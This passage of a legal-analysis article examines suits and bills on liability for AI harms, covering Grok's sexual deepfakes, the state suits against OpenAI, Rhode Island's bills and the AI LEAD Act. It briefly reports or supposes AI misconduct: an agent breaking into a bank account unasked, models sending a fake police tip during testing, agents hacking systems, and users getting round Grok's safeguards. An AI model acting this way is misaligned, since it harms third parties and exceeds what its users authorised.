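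Both sides agreed that Grok should not make such images, so the dispute was about whether xAI's safeguards worked. On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still produce them. On March 9, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video of a real person from a photograph, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented. The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok on X had refused them.

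The companies argued that Grok could no longer produce child abuse material, but also that nobody can guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal. The judge did not decide whether one of the foundation's test images, which showed a fictional girl, was unlawful, but she thought there was enough doubt about the safeguards to make the case urgent and justify an order. This test is much easier for claimants to meet than the American test for orders against future images.

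xAI also argued that it should not pay for what malicious users do, according to the Cyprus Mail. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them alongside the users. She based the ban on undressing people on the GDPR and the ban on child abuse material on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts. Because she left xAI's own liability open, a victim who wants damages would still have to prove it.

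### The order and its reach

The judge banned xAI from making or spreading sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, unless those people have explicitly consented. She also banned it from making or spreading child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X Corp. and the Irish company may not offer Grok on X while xAI is in breach, although for X Corp. this applies only to breaches of the ban on undressing people. xAI must explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

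The ban protects only people who live in the Netherlands, but it does so wherever the user is. xAI would breach it if a user in Texas had Grok undress a woman who lives in Utrecht, but not if the same user chose a woman who lives in Dallas. In its press release, Offlimits (2026) announced that the ban "applies worldwide", reasoning that Grok does not know where the person in a photograph lives, so xAI must switch the function off for everyone. xAI may have to do that in practice, but the judge did not order it to protect people who live outside the Netherlands.

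The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not automatically suspend it. No appeal appears to have become public. If xAI appeals, it could challenge the judge's reasons for hearing the case against an American company. She relied partly on a GDPR rule that lets people sue in their home country over a company's use of their data. She treated the foundation as such a person, although a foundation has no personal data of its own. Collecting the penalties may also be difficult because American courts often refuse to enforce foreign ones, although Irish courts will generally enforce a Dutch judgment.

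### Organizations in US courts

An American group like Offlimits would have to meet the constitutional test for standing to sue in federal court, and representing victims would not be enough. It would have to show either that the defendant injured the group itself or that at least one of its members could have sued. If it relied on a member, the case would also have to fit the group's purpose and not require members to take part individually, which usually rules out damages.

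The Supreme Court applied these rules strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the Court found their claims of injury too speculative. The associations said the change had forced them to spend money on studies and public campaigns. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing".

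He distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair-housing group had standing because a landlord's agents had lied to the group's Black employee about vacant apartments. The lies had directly interfered with the group's advice to people looking for homes. A hotline for deepfake victims would fall somewhere between the two cases. It could argue that Grok flooded it with calls and disrupted its help to callers. xAI would answer that it had never dealt with the hotline, and that a group that exists to help victims cannot treat each new victim as an injury to itself.

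The hotline would be better placed to sue if it had a member whom Grok had depicted and who had reason to fear more images. But it would also need a cause of action, and the statutes on sexual deepfakes mostly give one to the person depicted. The nearest American equivalent of the Dutch rule is in Washington, D.C., where the local consumer law lets public interest groups sue over deceptive business practices. The city's highest court held in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021) that such a group need not show an injury of its own. A group could therefore challenge a company's false safety claims, but not the images themselves.

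### How a state can sue without a victim

Every US state has an attorney general, who can sue companies for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state acts on its own interest in having businesses obey its laws, so it does not need to identify anyone who lost something. A private plaintiff suing under these laws usually must have suffered a loss herself, and in Oregon, for example, she must have lost money or property.

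A state attorney general can also avoid several obstacles that AI companies have raised against private plaintiffs. State courts do not apply Article III. It is also harder for a company to move a state's case to federal court, because a state does not count as a citizen when a court decides whether the two sides are citizens of different states. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court kept Mississippi's suit over the price of computer screens in state court, even though the state wanted refunds for its residents.

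A victim's contract does not bind the government either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a cook had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer. The Supreme Court let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sue over his dismissal and seek compensation for him, because the agency had not signed the arbitration agreement. xAI responded to Ashley St. Clair's suit by suing her in Texas under its terms of service, but it would have a much harder time using those terms against a state.

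### The suits over Grok

Virginia and Oregon filed coordinated suits over Grok's sexual deepfakes on November 23, 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the first state suits over the issue, although the city of Baltimore had sued in March. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that each state sued in its own courts, and that the defendants are SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that formerly used the xAI name.

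Virginia alleges that the companies lied about which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them. It also alleges that they deliberately hid the risks. Oregon makes similar allegations and also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice.

The focus on safety claims is probably due to the defenses that end other cases. Section 230's protection for third-party content applies to state enforcement suits as well as private ones, but a company's promises about its product are its own words. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The theory also avoids the argument over whether a bikini picture is sexual enough, because the question is whether the company kept its promise. The Dutch judgment mentions evidence that would be useful for such a claim. Two days after X announced its January limits on Grok's edits,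 *The Guardian* reported that it had still been able to use Grok to make bikini videos of real women and post them on X.

In response to the suits, X's safety team pointed out that X and Grok ban such images and blamed people who deliberately got around the safeguards. This would be a good defense if only determined users could defeat the safeguards, because the companies' promises would then be broadly true. The states would have to show that ordinary requests were enough to produce the images, or that the companies knew how often the safeguards failed. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued, and either side could use this as evidence.

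Oregon's added claim could matter more than the deception claims. A company can fix a false promise by withdrawing it, but if offering the tool without safeguards is itself unlawful, the company would have to make the tool safer. The claim is also riskier because it comes closer to attacking what Grok generates, and the companies will probably raise the free-speech arguments they are using against Minnesota's law.

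### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users.

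These allegations overlap with the private suits over the Florida State University shooting and the killing of Suzanne Adams, but the states have less to prove. A bereaved family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to the death, while a state suing over deception can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about risks it knew of, even if a jury would not blame ChatGPT for any particular crime. The states still have to identify specific false claims about safety, since courts treat vague praise of a product as harmless sales talk.

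| Suit | Main allegation | What the court can order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offlimits against xAI and X | Grok undresses people without consent | A ban, which the judge granted | €100,000 a day for disobeying, up to €10 million per company |
| Virginia against SpaceX and others | False claims about safeguards | An injunction, restitution to consumers, return of gains | Up to $2,500 per willful violation |
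| Oregon against SpaceX and others | False claims, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards | An injunction, return of gains | Up to $25,000 per willful violation |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | False claims that ChatGPT was safe | Usually an injunction and restitution, depending on the state | Depends on the state |

The maximum total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Suppose a company made ten false promises and 1,000 people in Oregon read each one. If each promise is one violation, Oregon could win at most $250,000. If each reader of each promise counts separately, there are 10,000 violations and the maximum is $250 million. Oregon has asked the court to count each false statement separately.

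### What the victims get

An injunction can protect people who never learn that they were at risk. If a court orders SpaceX to install an effective filter, it will also protect women whose pictures users would otherwise have made in private. No private plaintiff has yet won such an order against an AI company in the United States.

Money from these suits may not reach the people harmed. Civil penalties normally go to the state, and the Dutch judge ordered the companies to pay any penalties to Offlimits. Restitution returns what a company took from its customers, so in Virginia it could go to subscribers who paid for Grok because they believed the safety claims. A woman who appears in a picture has usually paid nothing, so she would get nothing back. Florida's main consumer protection statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so the state could not use it to compensate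 the people shot at the university.

Victims can still bring their own cases, and a state's suit can help them. The state may uncover internal documents that a private plaintiff could not afford to look for, and in Oregon a final judgment for the state counts as initial evidence of unlawful conduct when a consumer sues under the same statute. But many such cases settle, often with no admission of fault, and the company may insist on keeping the documents confidential.

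### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Congress told it to treat a platform's failure to remove an image like a breach of one of the FTC's own rules, so it can ask a federal court for penalties of about $53,000 per violation. It can also seek redress for people the breach injured, which may include damages. This is one of the few ways a public case could lead to payment for someone depicted in a fake, but that person cannot make the agency take her case.

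The rule covers sites and apps that mainly give the public a place to post, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. X is plainly covered, but the separate Grok app may not be, because it makes pictures for its user and is not mainly a place to share them. A victim can authorize someone else to send the removal request, so a support group can help even where it could not sue.

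The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power on behalf of people who never chose to use an AI system. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, leading employees to follow some of them around the store or search them. In a settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them, but the shoppers received no money.

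## Proposed liability rules for AI

The NO FAKES Act, the DEFIANCE Act and the bills on Section 230 would each address one kind of harm or one defense. Other bills would set general rules for injuries that AI systems cause, including a Rhode Island bill written specifically for non-users.

### Rhode Island's bills

The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) describes the gap the sponsors wanted to close. A victim can sue a user who meant to cause harm or should have expected it. But if the system causes harm that a careful user never wanted, the victim has no case against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

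Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a Senate version. Carson introduced a revised bill, H 8052, in February 2026. To see how the clauses work, suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to recover an unpaid $5,000 invoice, and the agent, without being told to, breaks into the customer's bank account and takes the money.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covers copies of those models that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for up to $1 million. Fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million can make the result a covered model in its own right. The definitions leave out a model that cost $5 million to fine-tune, probably by mistake.

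The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, drops these thresholds. Anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes an existing model, including a student who adapts a small open model, counts as a developer. But the clauses on defenses still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill does not define.

The two versions also differ on who can sue. The 2025 bill makes developers strictly liable to a "non-user" for injuries that would count as harm in an ordinary negligence case. The 2026 bill covers "all injuries", so users could sue as well. The shopkeeper's customer could sue under either if the agent runs on a model large enough to meet the 2025 thresholds.

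The customer must then show that the AI system caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. Taking the money would be theft, but theft requires a guilty state of mind. Both bills let the court presume that the system had the state of mind that a person acting the same way in similar circumstances would have had. The developer can offer evidence against the presumption, but it cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states.

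Under the 2025 bill, the developer is liable only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The 2026 bill changes the second condition, so that the developer is liable only if none of them intended the conduct or caused it by negligence. This closes a gap, because a user can foresee a small risk and still act reasonably in taking it, and under the 2025 bill the victim would then have had no claim against either the user or the developer. But if the shopkeeper had carelessly told the agent to get the money by any means, the customer could sue only the shopkeeper under ordinary law, even if the shopkeeper was bankrupt.

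If these conditions are met, the developer must pay damages no matter how careful it was. The closest existing rule makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work. The developer has two defenses. It can show that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function, as when an AI system misses a tumor that a competent radiologist would also have missed. Or it can show a "capabilities failure", in which the system did worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it.

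The 2026 bill, H 8052, makes both defenses "absolute" and extends them to liability under the common law and existing statutes, which could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist whom a careful human driver would also have hit, but a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the crash. Today the cyclist can sue over the missing sensor as a design defect. Under the bill, the car's developer could defeat that claim by proving that the system drove as well as a careful person.

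Neither bill applies to defamation, so someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal would still depend on existing law.

In 2025 a House committee held H 5224 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and a Senate committee did the same with its version. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists the revised House bill among those that failed in the 2026 session.

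### Weil's argument and the industry's objections

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supported the 2025 bill, arguing in the sponsors' press release that companies with powerful but poorly controlled systems are taking risks with innocent people, and that current law does not always hold them accountable. In October 2026 he warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main US hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent. The warning came just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

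Negligence law leaves a gap because the victim usually has to show which reasonable precaution the defendant failed to take. If nobody knows how to stop AI agents from misbehaving, a developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability puts the loss on the developer, which earns money from the agent and decides when to release it.

TechNet, a network of technology companies, asked legislators to reject H 8052. Its weakest objection is that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety (TechNet, 2026). If a filter costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million in injuries, a company that is liable regardless of care saves $2 million by installing it. Under negligence law, the company might save money by leaving the filter out if victims could not prove that a careful developer would have used it.

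TechNet's point about open models is stronger. A developer that releases a model for anyone to adapt could owe damages for an injury involving a product it had never heard of. The 2026 bill makes this problem worse by dropping the thresholds, though TechNet had criticized them. Its regional director, Gilrein (2025), called the $100 million limit arbitrary and likely to become outdated quickly.

TechNet also objects that the presumption about mental states treats software as human. But the presumption only determines how the law classifies an act. Without it, a developer could defeat any claim that requires intent by pointing out that software has none.

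Another objection is that general-purpose models have no human standard of care to meet. Courts could often find one, because under the bill the standard depends on what the system was doing when it caused the injury, and standards already exist for driving or giving medical advice. Courts would have more trouble with tasks that no person performs, such as answering a million customers at once.

TechNet's last concern is that nobody can trace an injury to a particular development decision. Under H 8052, the victim would need to prove only that the system's conduct caused her injury, not which development decision led to it.

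The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, says that developers can rarely see how their customers use a model. It wants each party to be responsible for the steps it controls. The bill already does this in part, since the developer is not liable if a user or intermediary was careless. When everyone downstream has been careful, though, the coalition's principle leaves the victim with nobody to sue. The coalition also fears that Rhode Island would lose access to the best models, which is plausible because a company could withdraw from a small state more easily than from California.

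### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a national product liability bill. It would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that chatbot companies are still contesting in court. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company could not argue that nobody designed the harmful behavior.

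According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, the drafters took part of the bill from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- It was careless in designing the system. The plaintiff must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".
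- It carelessly failed to give adequate warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is strictly liable on this ground, and the plaintiff need not have bought anything from it.

The bill does not make clear whether a plaintiff who relies on strict liability must also prove that a safer design existed. If she must, strict liability adds little to the first ground.

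The bill defines harm much more broadly than ordinary product liability does. Besides physical injury and property damage, it includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The bill qualifies emotional distress with the words "highly offensive to a reasonable person", a test that a fabricated sexual image would probably meet.

Individuals, classes of individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue in federal court for damages, injunctions and legal fees. Companies could not, even though two section headings refer to harm to a "business". Wolf River Electric, which blames Google's AI summaries for its cancelled contracts, would therefore get no claim of its own. A plaintiff would have four years from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would start at age 18.

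The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it in a way contrary to its intended purpose. A man who used a general chatbot to plan a shooting would therefore be a deployer and liable in his own right. If a developer does not specify what its system is for, a court looks at how the company marketed and distributed it. If a company advertises an image generator as uninhibited, for example, its users could argue that they used it as intended.

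If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer can be liable in its place. This would help someone injured by a company's product that runs on a foreign model. The bill is less clear when both are at fault. It makes each jointly and severally liable, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". A court might read that as making each liable only for its own share, which would leave the victim in the earlier $1 million example with half her award if the jury blamed the user and the developer equally. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues proposed full joint and several liability instead.

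The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. SpaceXSI's $100 cap and its ban on class actions would probably be unenforceable. The clause that sent Ashley St. Clair's case toward Texas would be too, if a court agrees that requiring one forum rules out the others. The bill would apply to suits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so a woman whom Grok depicted in January 2026 could still use it if she had not already sued.

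The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. Minnesota could therefore continue to ban nudification tools. But the bill leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company could still argue that a user supplied the harmful content.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed its status as introduced. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

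### Newer bills on AI agents

In the fall of 2026, reports of agents breaking into computer systems prompted narrower bills. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. The proposal would help the customer in the earlier example, but not someone whom a chatbot defamed or whose picture it altered.

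Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, is closer to Rhode Island's approach. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. A developer could be liable even if it took reasonable care. Trahan had not formally introduced the bill when she released the draft, so it has little time left in this Congress.

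### Bills that would override state law

Most American liability law is state law, so a federal bill that overrides state rules on AI could remove claims without mentioning lawsuits. The effect depends on whether the bill blocks only laws about AI or also the general law of negligence, defamation and defective products.

A June 2026 House draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence suits should survive because they do not rely on a law that targets AI. A law like H 8052 is at greater risk because it singles out developers, though its supporters could argue that it regulates injuries, not development. Minnesota's ban would have a better chance of surviving because it concerns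 what a service lets its users do.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators' September draft of a broader bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under the version that Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty that a government department enforces does not in itself give an injured person a right to sue, but she might cite a breach as evidence of negligence if the bill left her state-law claim intact.

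Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act of March 2026 leaves more to private plaintiffs. The bill would make developers and deployers liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The bill would override certain state rules on AI, but a general savings clause may preserve state laws that apply to every business.

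Anthropic also circulated a bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would do little for an individual harmed by an altered photograph or a shooting. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough". If the new version overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk, victims would keep their existing claims. If it overrides any state rule on the safety of AI models, a company could argue that this includes a jury's verdict on a chatbot's design.

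Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new regulation. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The two positions are compatible only if the general state law that makes creators liable stays in force.

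### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson gives the fullest argument for leaving liability law alone. His main historical example is the elevator, to which nineteenth-century courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care while legislatures added detailed rules that became outdated. Minnesota, for example, required licensed elevator attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves.

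He says a company can be at fault for defamation if it designs a system carelessly or keeps publishing a falsehood after learning of it, even if no human chose the words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a phone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The defamation cases against Google support his view so far, because Robert Starbuck and James Keene have defeated motions to dismiss, at least in part, without a new statute.

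Dickinson concedes that the fault behind an accident can be impossible to trace. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, nobody may be able to say which design choice was responsible. He offers several solutions within existing law. One is to leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance. Another is for courts to presume carelessness in the kind of accident that rarely happens without it, as they have in cases over cars that accelerated on their own. He also calls strict liability a "viable path" for AI systems that physically injure users or bystanders. Rhode Island's sponsors wanted a similar rule, but his would come through the common law.

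He also cites a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the task, human or AI. Suppose that human drivers cover 80 percent of all miles and cause two crashes per million miles, while AI systems cover the rest and cause one. The average is 1.8, so an AI system that causes 1.5 is reasonable. If AI systems later cover 80 percent of the miles, the average falls to 1.2 and the same system is negligent. The standard would not rise this way under Rhode Island's test, which compares the system only with careful humans.

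The common law can adapt only if courts decide cases. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death and Starbuck's suit against Meta both settled before any appeal. Companies can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the rest, which slows the adaptation that Dickinson relies on.

Judges would also have difficulty closing some gaps. Jane Doe's complaint about an altered photograph fits poorly with both product liability and most deepfake statutes. Section 230 is an act of Congress, so state courts cannot override it by developing the common law. Dickinson himself criticizes Section 230 as a special rule that protects only online companies.

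The trade association NetChoice (2026) made a similar argument against an Illinois bill on chatbot liability, saying that AI systems are not products and that the state's fraud and negligence laws are enough. But OpenAI is arguing in the Florida State University case that it owed the victims no duty to warn. If courts accepted both positions, the victims would lose their product liability claim and much of their negligence claim. The case for relying on existing law is therefore strongest for false statements and weakest for sexual images and for agents that act on their own.

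### The three claimants under the two proposals

The table shows whether each proposal would give the victim a new claim against the developer. It includes a customer whose money an AI agent took, as well as the people who were depicted in a sexual deepfake, falsely accused, or shot.

| Victim | Rhode Island's 2025 bill | Rhode Island's 2026 bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a sexual deepfake that a user requested | No | No | Yes, if a careless or defective design caused it |
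| Person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal | No | No | Yes, within First Amendment limits |
| Person shot by a user who asked for help | No | No | Yes, if a careless or defective design helped cause the shooting |
| Person whose money an agent took unasked | Yes, if the model is large enough | Yes | Yes, with proof of a careless or defective design |

Rhode Island's bills would help few of the people now suing, because in their cases a user usually wanted the image or advice that caused the harm. A woman would have a better case under the bills if a user asked for an ordinary picture of her and the system made it sexual on its own.

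The killing of Suzanne Adams is harder to classify. Her son intended to kill her, but he probably did not intend ChatGPT to feed his delusions. The bills' test is whether the user intended the system's conduct, so her estate could argue that they apply. OpenAI would cite the press release in which the sponsors say developers would not be liable for harm caused by a user's intentional behavior. The estate would also have to show that a person who had written ChatGPT's messages would have been negligent.

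The AI LEAD Act would do more for the people now suing. A shooting victim would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but she would still have to prove that its design contributed to the attack. The Tumbler Ridge families' complaint that OpenAI did not call the police would remain a negligence claim, as it would under the European directive.

Doe could recover for distress and lost pay if she showed that a safer design would have prevented the picture. A falsely accused person could sue over damage to his reputation. But Congress cannot waive the constitutional rules on fault, so a public figure like Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice.

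Some people would gain nothing from either proposal. Someone who knows only that a model trained on her photograph could not identify any harmful conduct under Rhode Island's bills, and she would struggle to show a concrete injury in federal court. Among the 80 women whose images never left users' accounts, those who did not know about the images also could not sue under the AI LEAD Act.
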